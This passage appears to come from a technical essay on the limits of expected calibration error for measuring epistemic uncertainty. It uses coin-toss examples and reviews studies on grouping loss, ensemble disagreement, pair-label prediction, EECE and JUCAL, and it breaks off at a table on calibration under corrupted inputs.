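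Calibration error can be lowest for the model that distinguishes least between inputs. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives an example with decision trees, which sort inputs into groups by yes-or-no tests. A tree with no tests, which puts every input in one group, had a calibration loss of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.15. A tree that predicted only 0 or 1 had a slightly lower grouping loss, 0.12, but a calibration loss of 0.29.

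### Estimating grouping loss by splitting the inputs

We can't measure grouping loss directly because we don't observe the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues put a lower bound on it by using the inputs as well as the outputs. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the inputs where its confidence is 0.7. If we split those inputs into two equal regions and the model is right 60% of the time in one and 80% in the other, the true probabilities must have a variance of at least 0.1² = 0.01. The variance may be larger, because the probabilities can also differ within each region.

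In world B, suppose half of the coins are copper and half are silver. If the copper coins are exactly the ones biased towards heads, splitting by metal gives frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, and the bound equals the full grouping loss of 0.16. If only three quarters of the copper coins are biased towards heads, and three quarters of the silver ones towards tails, the frequencies are 0.7 and 0.3 and the bound is 0.04. If the metal has nothing to do with the bias, the bound is zero, just as it would be for fair coins. A high bound therefore proves that the model is pooling inputs that differ, but the model may still be doing so when the bound is zero.

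The estimate depends heavily on the choice of regions, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues used a decision tree to find splits that separated right predictions from wrong ones. They fitted the tree on one half of the data and measured the frequencies on the other half. For neural networks, they split on the values in the network's second-to-last layer rather than the raw pixels. Small regions differ by chance, and predictions in the same bin have slightly different confidences. Both effects would inflate the estimate, so they corrected for each. In simulations where they knew the true grouping loss, the corrected bound came close to it once the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

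In 2022 they applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They found the same on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of corrupted images, but little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They also tested BART, a language model, on deciding whether a question belonged to a given topic. They found grouping loss on five topics that were absent from its fine-tuning data, but no evidence of any on the five it had trained on.

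Perez-Lebel and colleagues corrected the networks' confidence with isotonic regression, which maps each confidence to an estimate of its accuracy without reversing the order of the predictions. This calibrated the network ConvNeXt Tiny on ImageNet-R, but it remained strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the other. A correction that uses only the confidence cannot fix this, because it gives the same new value to all inputs that had the same old one.

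The results on ordinary photographs are weaker evidence than they may seem. If a picture plainly shows a cat, "cat" is certain to be right and every other answer is certain to be wrong. Most true probabilities on such images should then be close to 0 or 1, and a group of predictions that are right 70% of the time would have a grouping loss of nearly 0.21. An estimate near zero probably means that the tree found no simple way to separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones. That is still useful, because it suggests that the errors do not fall on one easily described kind of image. Perez-Lebel and colleagues say that identifying models without grouping loss would require an upper bound, which they do not have.

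### Equal scores, different predictions for the same person

An ensemble gives several probabilities for each input, but ECE uses only their average, as it did for the two tumour scans. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) are therefore right to write, in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, that ECE and similar measures "lack the capacity to quantify the variability" in confidence estimates, which they regard as obvious from the formulas.

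The coin example shows how this combines with grouping loss. Suppose an ensemble of two models predicts the tosses. Either both predict 0.5 for every coin, or one predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9.

| World | Members' predictions | ECE of the average | Variance between members | Squared distance of the average from the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all fair) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
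| A (all fair) | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| B (biased) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B (biased) | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

ECE is zero in every row, so it reflects neither the disagreement nor the error. Disagreement does not reliably indicate error either, since the two models in the third row agree completely and are both wrong. Johnson and colleagues produced a similar result with a simulated dataset, where an ensemble converged on a confident but wrong solution because its members could not represent the true pattern.

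Gharoun and colleagues also complain that averaging within bins hides wrong predictions made with high confidence. This objection is less convincing, because a calibrated model should be wrong on 5% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence, and those errors may be unavoidable. Their measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the average prediction, doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. They use it to test a method that lowers the confidence of predictions that seem likely to be wrong, based on similar held-out examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method reduced the number of confident errors, which is useful whatever the source of the uncertainty.

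In the coin table, computing ECE separately for each disagreeing model would reveal a problem, since a model that always predicts 0.9 is badly calibrated when half of the tosses are heads. But models can also disagree when each is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the chance of heads depends on both the metal and the size of a coin, and the four combinations are equally common. One model uses only the metal and the other only the size.

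| Coin | True probability | Metal model | Size model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large copper | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Small copper | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Large silver | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Small silver | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose copper coins land heads 70% of the time and silver coins 30%, and large coins land heads 70% of the time and small coins 30%. One model predicts these rates from metal alone, and another predicts them from size alone. Both models have an ECE of 0 and the same accuracy, but they contradict each other on half of the coins.

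The same thing happens with real patients. In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) trained 200 neural networks to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The networks differed only in the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On the test set, their ECE averaged 0.016 (standard deviation 0.004) and their AUROC averaged 0.862 (standard deviation 0.003). A hospital going by these scores could have picked any of them. Yet for some patients, the predicted risk of death differed between networks by as much as 57.5 percentage points. For a patient with that spread, at least one network must have been off by more than 28 points, whatever the true risk was.

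Some of the disagreement carried over into decisions. Dusenberry and colleagues set each network's threshold so that it would flag 70% of the patients who died. They show one patient for whom the networks' decisions agreed and another for whom they were split. The spread was not a simple function of the average prediction, so a doctor could not have worked it out from that average. The figure of 57.5 points is an extreme among many patients and 200 networks, not a typical value.

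In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) compared boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and other models on nine credit-risk datasets. Cavus trained up to 20 models per dataset and kept those with an AUROC within 5% of the best. When average confidence was above 0.90, the models almost always made the same decision about an applicant. Near the decision threshold of 0.5, between 50% and 80% of them disagreed with the best model.

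This result is better evidence about decisions than about epistemic uncertainty. Near the threshold, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the decision, so models can conflict there even if their probabilities are close. The 5% tolerance also admits models noticeably worse than the best. Still, the result shows that confidence can be a rough guide to which decisions would change under another model, at least in credit scoring.

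Cavus also tested whether recalibrating the models would make them agree more often. It did in five datasets where the models had been poorly calibrated. For applicants in the rarer class, average disagreement fell from about 14% to between 8% and 10%, depending on the method. In two small datasets whose models were already well calibrated, recalibration raised both ECE and disagreement. Cavus suspects that the 200 to 264 applicants available were too few to fit the corrections. Recalibration added no new information about the applicants to the models, so even where disagreement fell, the drop does not mean that the models had less epistemic uncertainty.

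### Does averaging an ensemble already account for ignorance?

One defense of ECE is that averaging an ensemble's predictions already accounts for epistemic uncertainty. If the members disagree about a patient, their average moves away from 0 and 1, and ECE can test whether such averages are calibrated. Someone who has to decide at once may need only the average.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show what is right about this. Suppose an ensemble's two members predict 0.1 and 0.9 for the fair coins, and we can use either one member or their average. A single member is off by 0.4, a squared error of 0.16, and its prediction implies a variance of 0.09 in the outcome. The average is exactly right and implies a variance of 0.25. Squared error and implied variance add up to 0.25 in both cases, so averaging has turned 0.16 of error into uncertainty that the prediction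 expresses. But averaging can only convert errors on which the members differ. If both members predict 0.5 for the biased coins, the average has the same error as each member.

As Dusenberry and colleagues note, the average also combines noise in the data with doubt about the model, and nobody can separate the two from the average alone. This matters if the decision can wait. Averaging all 200 networks removed differences between them that were enormous for some patients, but it raised AUROC for the whole dataset only from 0.862 to 0.864.

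Averaging two models' predictions can worsen ECE even when it brings them closer to the true probabilities. The metal model and the size model each have an ECE of 0 and an average squared distance of 0.04 from the true probabilities. Their average uses both metal and size, which halves that distance to 0.02. But the averaged model predicts 0.7 for large copper coins, which land heads 90% of the time, and 0.3 for small silver ones, which land heads 10% of the time. Its ECE is therefore 0.1, so choosing among the three models by ECE would rule out the one closest to the true probabilities.

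### Is the distinction clear enough to support the argument?

Another objection is that this criticism of ECE relies on a clear distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that there is no such distinction in how researchers use the terms. It lists at least four things that researchers want to measure: how uncertain a model's prediction is, how much that uncertainty would fall with more data, how well the model performs, and how much the outcomes themselves vary. Two terms cannot cover all four, and different papers use the same term for different quantities.

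They propose starting from the decision someone has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. A model's uncertainty is then the loss we would expect, according to the model, from acting on its prediction. This is the variance for squared error and the entropy for logarithmic loss. The reducible part is how much we should expect this uncertainty to fall after collecting more data. It depends on the loss function, the learning method and how the data is collected.

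By this standard, the disagreement within an ensemble is only an estimate of reducible uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the usual entropy-based measure on very simple models for which they could calculate the right answer, and found that it could be badly wrong when there was little data. The measure was still better than total uncertainty for choosing new examples to label. They suggest this is because it tracks what a model will learn from the next few examples better than what it would learn in the long run.

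Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and colleagues (2026) consider the distinction sound as long as one states what is allowed to change, such as the amount of data, the measurements taken or the type of model. Alamri and colleagues largely agree, and give an example from an experiment in which they knew the true probabilities. Very small neural networks, with only one or two hidden units, were more uncertain than they should have been even with 20,000 training examples. More data would not have removed the excess uncertainty, so it looked aleatoric, but larger networks removed it. In another test, a network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it more uncertain while making its probabilities more accurate, so lower uncertainty does not necessarily mean that a model knows more.

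These criticisms affect how we should describe the coins. Measured by squared error, the model's uncertainty about a toss is 0.25 in both worlds. In world B, single tosses of new coins that look alike would never reduce it, but repeated tosses of the same coin would bring it down to 0.09 for that coin. Whether the 0.16 difference counts as reducible therefore depends on which tosses we are allowed to make. In world A, repeated tosses would not help at all. ECE cannot detect this contrast between the worlds, even though we can describe it without the words "aleatoric" or "epistemic".

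## Measures that test estimates of epistemic uncertainty

Scores that use only a model's outputs and one toss of each coin cannot distinguish world A, where every coin is fair, from world B, where the coins have opposite biases, so they cannot show whether a model's reported epistemic uncertainty about the coins is real. Researchers have still proposed several such scores, along with others that need more than one label per input.

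### Replacing confidence with entropy

Laves, Ihler and colleagues introduced uncertainty calibration error (UCE) in *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference* (2019) and developed it in *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020). They worked with Monte Carlo dropout, a cheap substitute for an ensemble that runs one network many times on the same input while randomly disturbing its internal values. They average the outputs, take the entropy of the average and divide it by the largest possible entropy, which gives an uncertainty between 0 and 1. UCE groups predictions by this uncertainty and compares it with the error rate:

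$$\mathrm{UCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{err}(B_m) - \mathrm{uncert}(B_m)\bigr|$$

By this standard, 20% of the predictions with an uncertainty of 0.2 should be wrong. *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (2025) reports UCE for a galaxy classifier and describes it as a more general form of ECE.

Entropy reflects the probabilities of all the classes, whereas top-class ECE uses only the highest. But UCE computes entropy from the averaged prediction, so it discards the disagreement that was supposed to indicate epistemic uncertainty. The two tumour scans, one with predictions of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other with 0.9 and 0.1, both average to 0.5 and get an uncertainty of 1. Replacing entropy with disagreement would not help, because UCE compares uncertainty with the error rate, which includes errors that no model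 could avoid. If every member of an ensemble predicts 0.5 for fair coin tosses, there is no disagreement and more data would not improve its predictions, but it still gets half the tosses wrong.

Comparing entropy with an error rate is also a problem in itself. Laves and colleagues concede that the two need not match, but argue that lower uncertainty should still go with fewer errors. That would justify testing whether entropy ranks predictions correctly, but not whether it equals the error rate. A calibrated two-class model with confidence 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 and an error rate of 0.1. If the classifier in our worked example has two classes and the same confidence for every prediction in a row, its UCE is 0.32. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidences would have a UCE of 0.37, so the overconfident classifier gets the better score.

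Thompson and Desai (2026), in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, found the same defect by simulation. They generated predictions for 3 and 10 classes and drew each outcome from the predicted probabilities, so the predictions were perfectly calibrated. As they increased the sample size from ten thousand to ten million, ECE fell towards zero, but UCE levelled off above zero.

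Their replacement, variation calibration error, sorts each prediction's probabilities by size and records the true class's rank. It then compares the entropy of the average sorted probabilities in a bin with the entropy of the observed ranks. The difference did approach zero in their simulations. However, entropy ignores order, so a two-class model that always assigns 0.9 to its top class and is right only 10% of the time would also score zero. The measure still uses a single predictive distribution, and gives zero for a model that predicts 0.5 in either world of coins.

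### Predicting pairs of labels

Tossing each coin twice provides the missing information. Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict both results together. Let Q be the true probability of heads for a given coin. The chance of two heads is then Q² for that coin, and the average of Q² over all the coins. Subtracting the square of the average Q leaves the variance of Q:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{two heads}) - \mathbb{P}(\text{heads})^2 = \mathbb{E}[Q^2] - \mathbb{E}[Q]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

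| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frequency of two heads | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Square of the frequency of heads | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.16 |
| Frequency of heads after a first head | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The difference of 0.16 is the variance of the true probabilities, which is also the grouping loss of a model that always predicts 0.5. Johnson and colleagues compare the model to a student who looks at someone else's answer. Giving the model the first toss helps only if it lacks information about the coin's bias, so the change in its second prediction shows how much information it lacked.

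For a task with ten classes, the network outputs a ten-by-ten table of probabilities, one for each pair of labels, and trains on the usual logarithmic loss. Johnson and colleagues prove that if these pair predictions are calibrated, the variance computed from them is correct on average among inputs that receive the same output. They call this property second-order calibration. It also provides error bars. If the model reports a variance V, at least 95% of the coins with that reported variance have a true probability within $\sqrt{V/0.05}$ of its prediction. A variance of 0.0005 puts them within 0.1. World B's variance of 0.16 gives a distance of 1.8, which excludes no possible value because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

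Pairs can also test a model that never trained on them. If the model predicts p for a coin with true probability Q, the product of its errors on two independent tosses has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y_1 - p)(Y_2 - p)\bigr] = (Q - p)^2$$

In world B, the two errors have the same sign 82% of the time, so their product is 0.25 in those cases and −0.25 in the other 18%, which averages to 0.16. In world A, the product averages to zero. Johnson and colleagues use this product to correct a model's variance estimates on held-out data, and their guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated.

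They tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from more than 50 people for each CIFAR-10 test image, and treated the share of people choosing each label as its true probability. Their main measure was the gap between the variance a method reports and the actual squared error of its probabilities. They also made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image. SNGP is a network that estimates its uncertainty with an approximate Gaussian process. The figures are sums over the classes.

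| Method | Task | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Second-order calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | Original | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| SNGP | Original | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | Original | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Ensemble of 8 networks | Harder | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| SNGP | Harder | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | Harder | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |

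The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance did not change and its ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03. The two SNGP networks are the fairest comparison because they received the same labels and differed mainly in whether they trained on them as pairs. Both were 94.9% accurate on the original task.

Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, with two sampled replies to each request. They divided the model's probability for a given reply by its probability for the same reply when that reply was already in the input. A ratio near 1 means that including the reply barely changed its probability. Filtering replies by this ratio let the model answer more requests with fewer false statements than filtering by probability or by agreement among repeated samples. The ratio cannot exceed 1 for a calibrated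 model, but this model's ratio sometimes did, and it occasionally reached ten thousand or more when the first reply was malformed. Calibration is evidently much harder to achieve for pairs of sentences than for pairs of image labels.

### More than two labels

Two labels reveal the variance of the true probabilities but not their whole distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of labels. The predictor outputs a mixture, a list of possible true probabilities with a weight for each. If it cannot tell the coins apart, it should put all the weight on 0.5 in world A and split it equally between 0.1 and 0.9 in world B.

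A predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same mixture, the true probabilities follow the distribution given by that mixture. Ahdritz and colleagues prove, without assumptions about the data, that such a predictor's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs. A predictor that gives every input the same mixture can be higher-order calibrated, just as a constant prediction can have an ECE of zero, but its mixture would still show how much the true probabilities vary among the inputs it fails to distinguish.

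Nobody observes the true probabilities, so the test uses k independent labels per input and checks whether the predicted patterns of labels match the observed ones. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 it is the pair prediction of Johnson and colleagues. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Two labels are enough if we measure aleatoric uncertainty by the variance of the outcome, but not if we measure it by entropy.

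A third world of coins shows why. In world C, 32% of the coins always land heads, 32% always land tails and 36% are fair.

| | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads on two tosses | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Heads on three tosses | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Heads on four tosses | 0.3281 | 0.3425 |
| Average entropy of a coin | 0.47 bits | 0.36 bits |

Telling worlds B and C apart takes four tosses per coin and a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.014. For many decisions, knowing the variance would be enough, and it is 0.16 in both worlds.

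All these methods need extra labels. Ahdritz and colleagues can adapt a calibrated model after training by learning a mixture for each group of inputs the model treats alike, but the amount of data they need grows with the number of classes raised to the power k. For ten classes and four labels, that factor is 10,000. Extra labels are easy to get when a small model learns from a large one that can answer the same question repeatedly, and feasible when several people can label the same picture. But whether a patient survives can be observed only once, and a second doctor's opinion adds information about what doctors think, which may differ from what will happen to the patient.

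The labels must also be independent. Suppose someone records two tosses of a fair coin but, in a tenth of cases, copies the first result instead of recording the second. Two heads will then appear 27.5% of the time instead of 25%, and the method will give a variance of 0.025 when the true variance is zero. Annotators who see each other's answers would have the same effect.

### Expected epistemic calibration error

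Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a measure for ensembles and other second-order predictors of yes-or-no outcomes that needs only one label per input. Hoarau calls such a predictor epistemically calibrated if the outcome's frequency among all inputs that receive the same distribution over probabilities equals the mean of that distribution. For an ensemble, this means grouping inputs by the full list of its members' predictions. Inputs with predictions of 0.5 and 0.5 go in a different group from inputs with 0.1 and 0.9, although ECE would put them together.

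Hoarau then restates the condition in terms of epistemic uncertainty, defined as the variance between members. The members' average squared distance from the observed frequency should equal that variance. Expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) is the average gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{EECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\;\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}_h(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \mathrm{trust}(B_m)\;\right|$$

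Here H is the set of members, acc is the frequency of the outcome in the bin, conf$_h$ is member h's average prediction and trust is the average variance between members. Each bin groups inputs that have similar lists of member predictions. Hoarau proves that EECE converges to its exact value as the numbers of inputs, members and bins grow.

On simulated data with two overlapping classes, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) had an EECE of 0.07 after training on 10 examples and 0.007 after training on more than 50. Noise in the training data raised the EECE almost tenfold. Hoarau then compared nine methods on CIFAR-10, after compressing the images and splitting the task into ten yes-or-no questions such as "truck or not?". The last three methods in the table do not produce an ensemble, so Hoarau drew artificial members around each prediction. Hoarau included these methods only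 as illustrations and expected them to do badly. Each figure in the table is the average of Hoarau's rounded results over the ten questions.

| Method | ECE | EECE |
|---|---|---|
| DropConnect (randomly removes connections) | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.02 |
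| Random forest | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Distance to class centres | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood-based method | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The poor average EECE of Bayesian logistic regression comes entirely from trucks, for which its EECE was 0.24, compared with 0.00 for each of the other nine classes. Its ECE for trucks was also unusually high, at 0.19. Hoarau attributes the poor average to the method's straight decision boundaries, which do not suit complex images, but it seems at least as likely that the model for trucks failed to fit.

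### The variance cancels

Write r for the frequency of the outcome in a group of inputs with identical lists of predictions, and $\bar{h}$ for the average of the members' predictions h. The members' average squared distance from r splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h}(r - h)^2 = (r - \bar{h})^2 + \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h}(h - \bar{h})^2$$

EECE subtracts the last term, the variance between members, which leaves $(r - \bar{h})^2$, the squared calibration error of the average prediction. Hoarau derives the same identity to prove that the two definitions of epistemic calibration are equivalent. The identity also means that the exact measure does not test the size of the epistemic uncertainty.

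For the two-model ensemble in the coin example, the last column gives the difference between the variance the ensemble reports and the squared distance of its average prediction from the true probability. An evaluator could estimate that squared distance from pairs of tosses.

| World | Members' predictions | Variance | Exact EECE | Gap between variance and squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
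| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

EECE is zero for an ensemble that reports too much uncertainty, for one that reports too little, and for the two that report the right amount. More generally, suppose we move every ensemble's members twice as far from their average, and the results stay between 0 and 1. Exactly the same inputs still share a list of predictions, so the groups, frequencies and averages do not change. The exact EECE therefore stays the same, although every reported variance is four times as large.

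If the average prediction matches the frequency in each group, then the members' distance from the frequency is their distance from their own average, so the two quantities are equal however much the members disagree. The algebra therefore does not support Hoarau's claim that a calibrated model can be epistemically miscalibrated "if models disagree in a way that doesn't reflect their collective error". In the second row of the table, each member is off by 0.4, but someone who uses the average would not make that error.

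EECE tests whether an ensemble's disagreement carries extra information about the outcome, which ECE misses. Suppose the ensemble in world B predicts 0.5 and 0.5 for the coins that favour heads, and 0.1 and 0.9 for those that favour tails. Its average is always 0.5 and half the tosses are heads, so ECE is zero. But the amount of disagreement reveals which way each coin leans, and EECE is 0.16 because it examines the two groups separately. According to Hoarau's theorem on spread, the spread of an epistemically calibrated predictor carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean already gives. EECE is therefore a useful check for wasted information and detects part of grouping loss, but it doesn't show whether the spread is the right size.

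With real data, the cancellation is incomplete. EECE averages each member's predictions over a bin before comparing them with the observed frequency, which smooths out disagreements that vary between inputs. The variance it subtracts still includes those disagreements. A predictor whose average is well calibrated can therefore get a high EECE just because its members' disagreements vary between inputs.

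Hoarau's results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, suggest that this effect is large. The likelihood-based method was right at least 99% of the time on every question and had an ECE of 0.01, but its EECE was 0.14. The exact EECE can't be greater than the average squared error of the mean prediction. Given those figures, that error is at most about 0.05, even allowing for rounding, so the rest must come from how the score was estimated. Estimation may also account for some of the random forest's EECE of 0.04 on CIFAR-10. Miscalibration alone would produce that score only if the forest's average were typically off by about 0.2 within the groups, but its ECE was only 0.03. A hundred trees disagree in a different pattern on almost every image, and Hoarau sorted those patterns into only 100 bins. Hoarau found the estimate close to the exact value with about 200 bins and 10,000 test points,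 but that check used an ensemble of ten networks on data with two input variables.

### Testing sets of probabilities

Some researchers treat an ensemble as a set rather than a distribution. If two members predict 0.2 and 0.6, the set contains every probability from 0.2 to 0.6, and its width represents the epistemic uncertainty. This set, called a credal set, is valid if it contains the true probability for every input. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, point out that one observed label per input is not enough to establish validity. They instead test the weaker condition that some weighted average of the members, with weights that may vary by input, is calibrated for all the class probabilities together. If no such average exists, the set cannot be valid.

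The test first trains a separate network to choose the weights for averaging the models' predictions, using a proper scoring rule with a small added penalty for calibration error. It then computes the calibration error of the weighted average on new data. To find out how large an error chance alone would produce, it draws 100 sets of artificial labels from the weighted average's probabilities and computes the error on each. It rejects the set of models if the real error is larger than 95% of the artificial ones.

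In simulations, the test rejected valid sets of models about as often as its chosen error rate allows, and occasionally slightly more often. An earlier test by Mortier and colleagues had rejected far too rarely. Results on real images were less consistent. Jürgens and colleagues tested ensembles and dropout networks with two architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, using two measures of calibration error. On CIFAR-10, the two measures gave the same results. With either one, the test rejected the two VGG-19 dropout networks, which were about 90% accurate, but not a ResNet-18 dropout network that was 51% accurate. On CIFAR-100, the test rejected all six sets of models with one measure and only one set with the other, so the result depended mostly on the choice of measure.

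A rejection shows that the true probabilities lie outside the set for at least some inputs, but a pass is much less informative. In world B, two members that both predict 0.5 form a set containing only 0.5, which passes because 0.5 is calibrated, even though it is wrong for every coin. A very wide set also passes. Jürgens and colleagues give an example with one model that is always certain of the first class and another that is always certain of the second. Some mixture of the two is calibrated whatever the data, so the test never penalizes a set that overstates epistemic uncertainty.

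### Adjusting both kinds of uncertainty

*JUCAL* describes a method that tries to correct both kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble that someone has already trained. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, so it makes every prediction more cautious or every prediction bolder. It can't help an ensemble that is too cautious on familiar inputs and too bold on unfamiliar ones. JUCAL uses two numbers. The first, $c_1$, is an ordinary temperature for each member. The second, $c_2$, stretches or shrinks the distance between each member's scores $f_m$ and their average $\bar{f}$:

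$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1 - c_2)\,\bar{f}(x) + c_2\, f_m(x)}{c_1}\right)$$

Suppose there are two classes and two members, with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$. If both members predict 0.75 for an input, their predictions stay the same. If they predict 0.9 and 0.5, stretching moves the predictions to 0.96 and 0.25, and their average falls from 0.70 to 0.61. JUCAL chooses the values of $c_1$ and $c_2$ that maximize the likelihood of the held-out labels.

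The researchers tested JUCAL on language models fine-tuned for six text-classification tasks, using either all the training data or a tenth of it. JUCAL reduced logarithmic loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods, and reduced the number of classes needed to reliably include the right answer by up to 20%. On most datasets, five models with JUCAL did better than fifty with temperature scaling, and took about a tenth of the computation to run. JUCAL also improved the ranking of predictions by uncertainty, which temperature scaling of the averaged prediction hardly affects.

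These substantial gains in prediction do not show that the separate uncertainties are correct. The likelihood depends only on the averaged prediction and one label per input. If an ensemble predicts 0.1 and 0.9 for every coin, the average stays at 0.5 for any $c_1$ and $c_2$, so the likelihood is the same for every pair in either world. JUCAL can learn how much weight to give disagreement only where changing the disagreement changes the average.

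Some indirect evidence supports the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. When the 50-model ensembles were trained on all the training data instead of a tenth of it, their estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six tasks, while their estimated aleatoric uncertainty showed no consistent decline. This pattern is expected, but it is little evidence that the amounts are right. The researchers call for more work on interpreting the scale of both estimates, and note that they used rather large calibration sets.

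### Errors that all the members share

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, object to using the spread of an ensemble as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A model's expected error consists of noise in the outcome, bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction over many repetitions of the whole training process. Variance is how much the predictions scatter around that average. Both are epistemic, since better data or a better model could reduce them, but an ensemble's spread can reflect only the variance.

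Disagreement among networks usually reflects only part of the epistemic uncertainty. If the networks share a training set and differ only in their random seeds, their disagreement measures how much the result depends on the seed, but not how much it would change with a different sample of data. The 200 intensive-care networks of Dusenberry and colleagues differed only in their seeds, so even a spread of 57.5 percentage points did not include any variation from training on a different sample of patients.

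Bias also distorts the aleatoric estimate. A network that learns to predict both a value and its noise includes its own systematic errors in the noise estimate, because both make the outcomes differ from the prediction. If the true noise has a variance of 1 and the prediction is always off by 2, the learned variance will be 1 + 2² = 5. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with a curve that oscillates rapidly and almost without noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble flattened the oscillations and gave high aleatoric but low epistemic uncertainty there. Anyone relying on those estimates would wrongly conclude that more data would not help on the left, where it would help most.

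Hoarau replies that the two positions are complementary, since bias may prevent anyone from estimating epistemic uncertainty in general, but a second-order predictor can still be trusted locally if it is epistemically calibrated. To measure error, Jiménez and colleagues compare a prediction with the true probability for that input, while Hoarau compares it with the average frequency among inputs that receive the same predictions. In world B, an ensemble whose members all predict 0.5 satisfies Hoarau's condition perfectly, yet its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero and its prediction is off by 0.4 on every coin. We could trust its prediction for the frequency of heads in the whole group, but not its estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is what the objection was about.

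Repeated labels are a better approach because two independent labels per input give partial access to the true probabilities. Jiménez and colleagues argue that second-order methods have no such access, which makes a complete account of epistemic uncertainty unattainable. The variance from pair prediction includes errors that all members of an ensemble would share, averaged over inputs that the model treats alike. On CIFAR-10H, the ensemble's spread accounted for only about a quarter of its squared error, while the variance estimated by the SNGP network trained on pairs almost exactly matched that network's squared error. However, the test images came from the same source as the training images. Jiménez and colleagues also count a change in the kind of input as a source of epistemic uncertainty, and pairs of labels for clean images cannot show how large a model's errors will be on blurred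 ones.

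## What happens to calibration when inputs are corrupted

A model's calibration depends on the distribution of its inputs. In the worked example, a different mix of patients was enough to raise the classifier's ECE. Corruption can harm calibration more than a change of mix, because it can alter both the model's confidence and how often the model is right. A model with an ECE of zero on clean images can have almost any ECE on blurred ones.

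People who ask whether a model copes with noise may mean different things. ECE computed on noisy data tests only whether the model's probabilities are calibrated on noisy inputs. Stability measures track how far noise moves the probability for one particular input, and adversarial tests search for the small change that does the most harm.

### Steady confidence and calibrated confidence

Suppose models A and B both give every clean picture a confidence of 90% and are right 90% of the time. Noise then cuts both models' accuracy to 60%. A's confidence stays at 90%, while B's falls to 60%.

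| Model | Clean confidence | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Noisy confidence | Noisy accuracy | Noisy ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
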